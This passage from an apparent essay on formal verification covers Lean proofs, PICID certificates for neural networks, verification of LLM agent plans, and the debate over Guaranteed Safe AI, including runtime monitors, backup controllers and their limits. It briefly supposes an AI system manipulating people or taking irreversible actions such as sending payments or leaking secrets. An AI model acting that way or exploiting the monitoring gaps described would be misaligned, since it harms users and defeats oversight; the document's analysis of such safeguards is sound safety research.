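
Mathematics in Lean comes closest to the SAT precedent. A theorem's statement is exact, and Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. An AI system can submit a thousand faulty proofs and one correct one, and only the correct one will pass. The faulty proofs use computing time but do not mislead anyone.

The method also works for software whose requirements are mathematical. Philipp describes a 2026 project in which Ho and colleagues verified Rust code from SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. AI agents wrote the proofs and Lean checked them. Some steps used `native_decide` or a similar command, which requires trusting Lean's compiler as well.

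People still have to read the statement of the theorem, and the previous section showed how easily it can differ from what someone meant. They also have to check which axioms the proof uses. The Lean files exported in *LLM2SMT*, for example, state the formula as a list of axioms and derive a contradiction from them. That is a reasonable way to refute a formula, but the result applies to the original problem only if the axioms match it.

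How much people have to read to understand the statement being proved varies a great deal. For a well-known conjecture, a few lines may be enough, and many mathematicians can examine them. If an AI system develops a new theory with its own definitions, people have to understand those definitions before they know what it has proved. A checker can confirm a proof of any length its memory allows but does not reduce the time people need to read the statement.

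### Certificates for neural networks

Researchers can try to prove something about a network itself instead of checking what it produces. They specify a range of inputs and ask whether any of them leads to a forbidden output. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that none does. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that answers such questions and writes certificates in Alethe, one of the SMT formats described earlier.

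PICID handles networks in which each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. An example from Isac and colleagues has three inputs, i₁, i₂ and i₃, each between 0 and 1. Its two neurons compute

v₁ = max(i₁ − i₂, 0) and v₂ = max(2i₂ + i₃, 0),

and the output is v₂ − v₁. Suppose we want to show that the output can never be −2 or less. The sum 2i₂ + i₃ is never negative, so v₂ always equals it. For v₁ there are two cases:

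- **i₁ − i₂ is negative.** Then v₁ = 0 and the output is v₂, which is at least 0.
- **i₁ − i₂ is zero or positive.** Then v₁ = i₁ − i₂ and the output is 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁. This is at least −1, since i₂ and i₃ are at least 0 and i₁ is at most 1.

Neither case allows −2. Each neuron in a larger network can have two cases, so each added neuron can double the number of combinations. PICID represents each neuron's case with a SAT variable. The SAT solver CaDiCaL searches the combinations, while Marabou, an existing neural network verifier, looks for Farkas multipliers that refute them. PICID translates CaDiCaL's LRAT steps and the multipliers into a single Alethe proof, which Carcara checks.

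The table shows what happened to the "unsatisfiable" answers from the parallel version of PICID:

| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Answers | Valid certificate | Certificate with holes | Invalid certificate | Check unfinished | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Cersyve | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
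| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the certificates were valid, based on the 532 whose checks finished, of which 527 passed. PICID gave 598 "unsatisfiable" answers, about 88 per cent of which had a confirmed certificate. The answers with no certificate came from preprocessing, which PICID does not yet certify.

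The certificates also exposed an error on one Cersyve problem, where PICID answered "unsatisfiable" although Marabou found a solution. Floating-point rounding probably caused the mistake. The certificate for this answer had holes that marked the cases PICID might have got wrong. A user who accepted only complete certificates would not have relied on the answer.

Writing detailed certificates limits which methods a verifier can use. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier, uses approximations that are hard to justify step by step. On ACAS Xu, it gave 135 "unsatisfiable" answers to PICID's 110, and took an average of 76 seconds for each, compared with 618 for PICID. But its checker confirmed only 58 of the 135, while 98 of PICID's 110 were confirmed. NeuralSAT's checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make the same rounding errors as the verifier. Carcara is also unverified, but it uses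 exact arithmetic.

Large language models have billions of parameters, so certificates would have to become far more compact to cover them. A more basic difficulty is deciding what to prove. For ACAS Xu, the property to prove involves a few numbers describing the aircraft and a few describing the advice to the pilot. Even there, a certificate covers only the network's output and doesn't show that the sensors work or that the pilot follows the advice. For a language model, nobody knows how to express "gives no harmful answer" as a set of inequalities.

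### Open-ended advice and action

Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment. A certificate could show that the dose is below a published maximum, but the dose may still be too high for a patient with kidney disease. To certify that the advice is good, someone would first have to define "good" precisely enough for a program to check, and describe the patient just as precisely.

The same problem arises when AI agents act on a computer or control a machine. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on the formal verification of agents' plans and identifies specification as a bottleneck. Software can translate ordinary-language instructions into formal specifications that are usually well formed but often differ in meaning from the instructions. Verifying a plan against a mistranslated specification can create false assurance.

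Checking actions one at a time also has limits. The survey describes a study of agents that carry out transactions for users, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Monitoring agents while they run is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees cover only the next step or a short sequence of steps.

*MAGS* (2026) presents a system that builds a formal description of a domain and uses Dafny to verify what agents produce for it. For graphics-processor programs and robots, every output that Dafny verified also passed an independent safety test, but the formal descriptions of these two domains already included the properties that the test measured. For terminal commands, the two checks sometimes disagreed, which *MAGS* attributes to the quality of the formal description.

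### The dispute over guaranteed safety

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should build powerful AI systems so that they provably meet requirements set by humans. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a family of approaches with a similar goal. Each combines three components:

- **A world model** describes what would happen as a result of the AI system's output.
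- **A safety specification** states which properties the system must satisfy.
- **A verifier** checks that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification.

The AI system can act on the world only through output that has passed the verifier. As with a SAT solver, people would not have to understand how the system arrived at its output, but they would have to trust the world model and the specification, which together correspond to the encoding of a SAT problem.

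Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that such proofs concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He points to the Mars lander Perseverance. Its software was guaranteed to run as designed, but no proof covered the physical landing or ruled out a defective transistor.

The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which one of the proposal's supporters published in early 2025, accepts that the guarantees concern a model but replies that the model does not have to be exact. For example, the model may specify only that a temperature will stay below 50, without predicting the temperature. If the model allows everything that can really happen, then an outcome it rules out cannot occur. The essay calls such a model a "sound overapproximation".

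The reply is logically correct, for the same reason that an "unsatisfiable" answer is still right if a SAT encoding omits a requirement. The difficulty is showing that the model allows for everything that can happen. Abdulaziz and Kurz could prove in Isabelle that every valid plan satisfies their formula, because a plan has a mathematical definition. The physical world has no such definition, so evidence that a model covers everything has to come from measurement and experience. Engineers have plenty of such evidence for railways and aircraft, two of the areas where the essay suggests this approach could be useful.

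A model can also be sound but useless. If it allows anything to happen, it is sound because it leaves nothing out, but no one can use it to prove that an action is safe. A critic commenting on the essay calls it "risible" to claim that researchers can build sound models that are precise enough to be useful. Another comment includes a request for a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a verifier would need to show that an AI system will not manipulate people. This seems the hardest objection to answer, since manipulation can work through ordinary sentences whose effects depend on the reader.

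The essay describes a table-tennis robot that its developers trained entirely in simulation. They could not model the contact between the ball and the soft rubber exactly, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot could then beat most people. However, according to the essay, this approximation has no certified error bound. The robot's success shows that the model was good enough to win games, but not that it covers everything the ball might do.

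Supporters also propose a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs. If the two diverge, a simpler and more cautious system takes over. The critic who used the word "risible" likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That objection is too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right. A monitor can detect when the model is wrong, though possibly too late.

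Dickson also objects that guarantees will cover only short periods. The essay replies that short periods can be enough. In one design, the verifier has to show only that a cautious backup controller could still return the system to safety after the advanced controller's next step or two, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. This design suits machines that can slow down or stop. It is less helpful for an agent that sends a payment or publishes a secret, because no backup controller can undo those actions.

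Dickson also says that most advocates promise zero failure rates. The essay rejects this claim and distinguishes several types of guarantee. Some proofs establish that an event cannot happen in the model, while others put an upper limit on its probability, such as a 1 per cent chance that a component will overheat. The essay adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so people can examine them. It argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, without claiming that it will succeed or address every risk from AI.

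Much depends on how much AI systems can help. The essay expects them to greatly speed up building world models and verifying systems against them. Philipp's project supports part of this, since agents wrote proofs on a scale that few human teams could match. But the hardest errors to find were in the specifications, which still needed review. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and *MAGS* also suggest that AI systems have reduced the work of writing proofs much faster than the work of specifying what to prove.

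In another comment on the essay, a reader who broadly agrees with the critics still thinks AI systems could put parts of the plan to practical use in software security. Programs are easier to specify than people or weather, and methods for verifying them already exist.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists a related idea, in which people turn part of what an AI system has learned into an ordinary program with a formal proof, then run that program instead of the AI system. The report describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct. It also explains that this alternative cannot cover everything. For example, a physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write the method down as a program, but cannot write a program for how they recognise their own mother.
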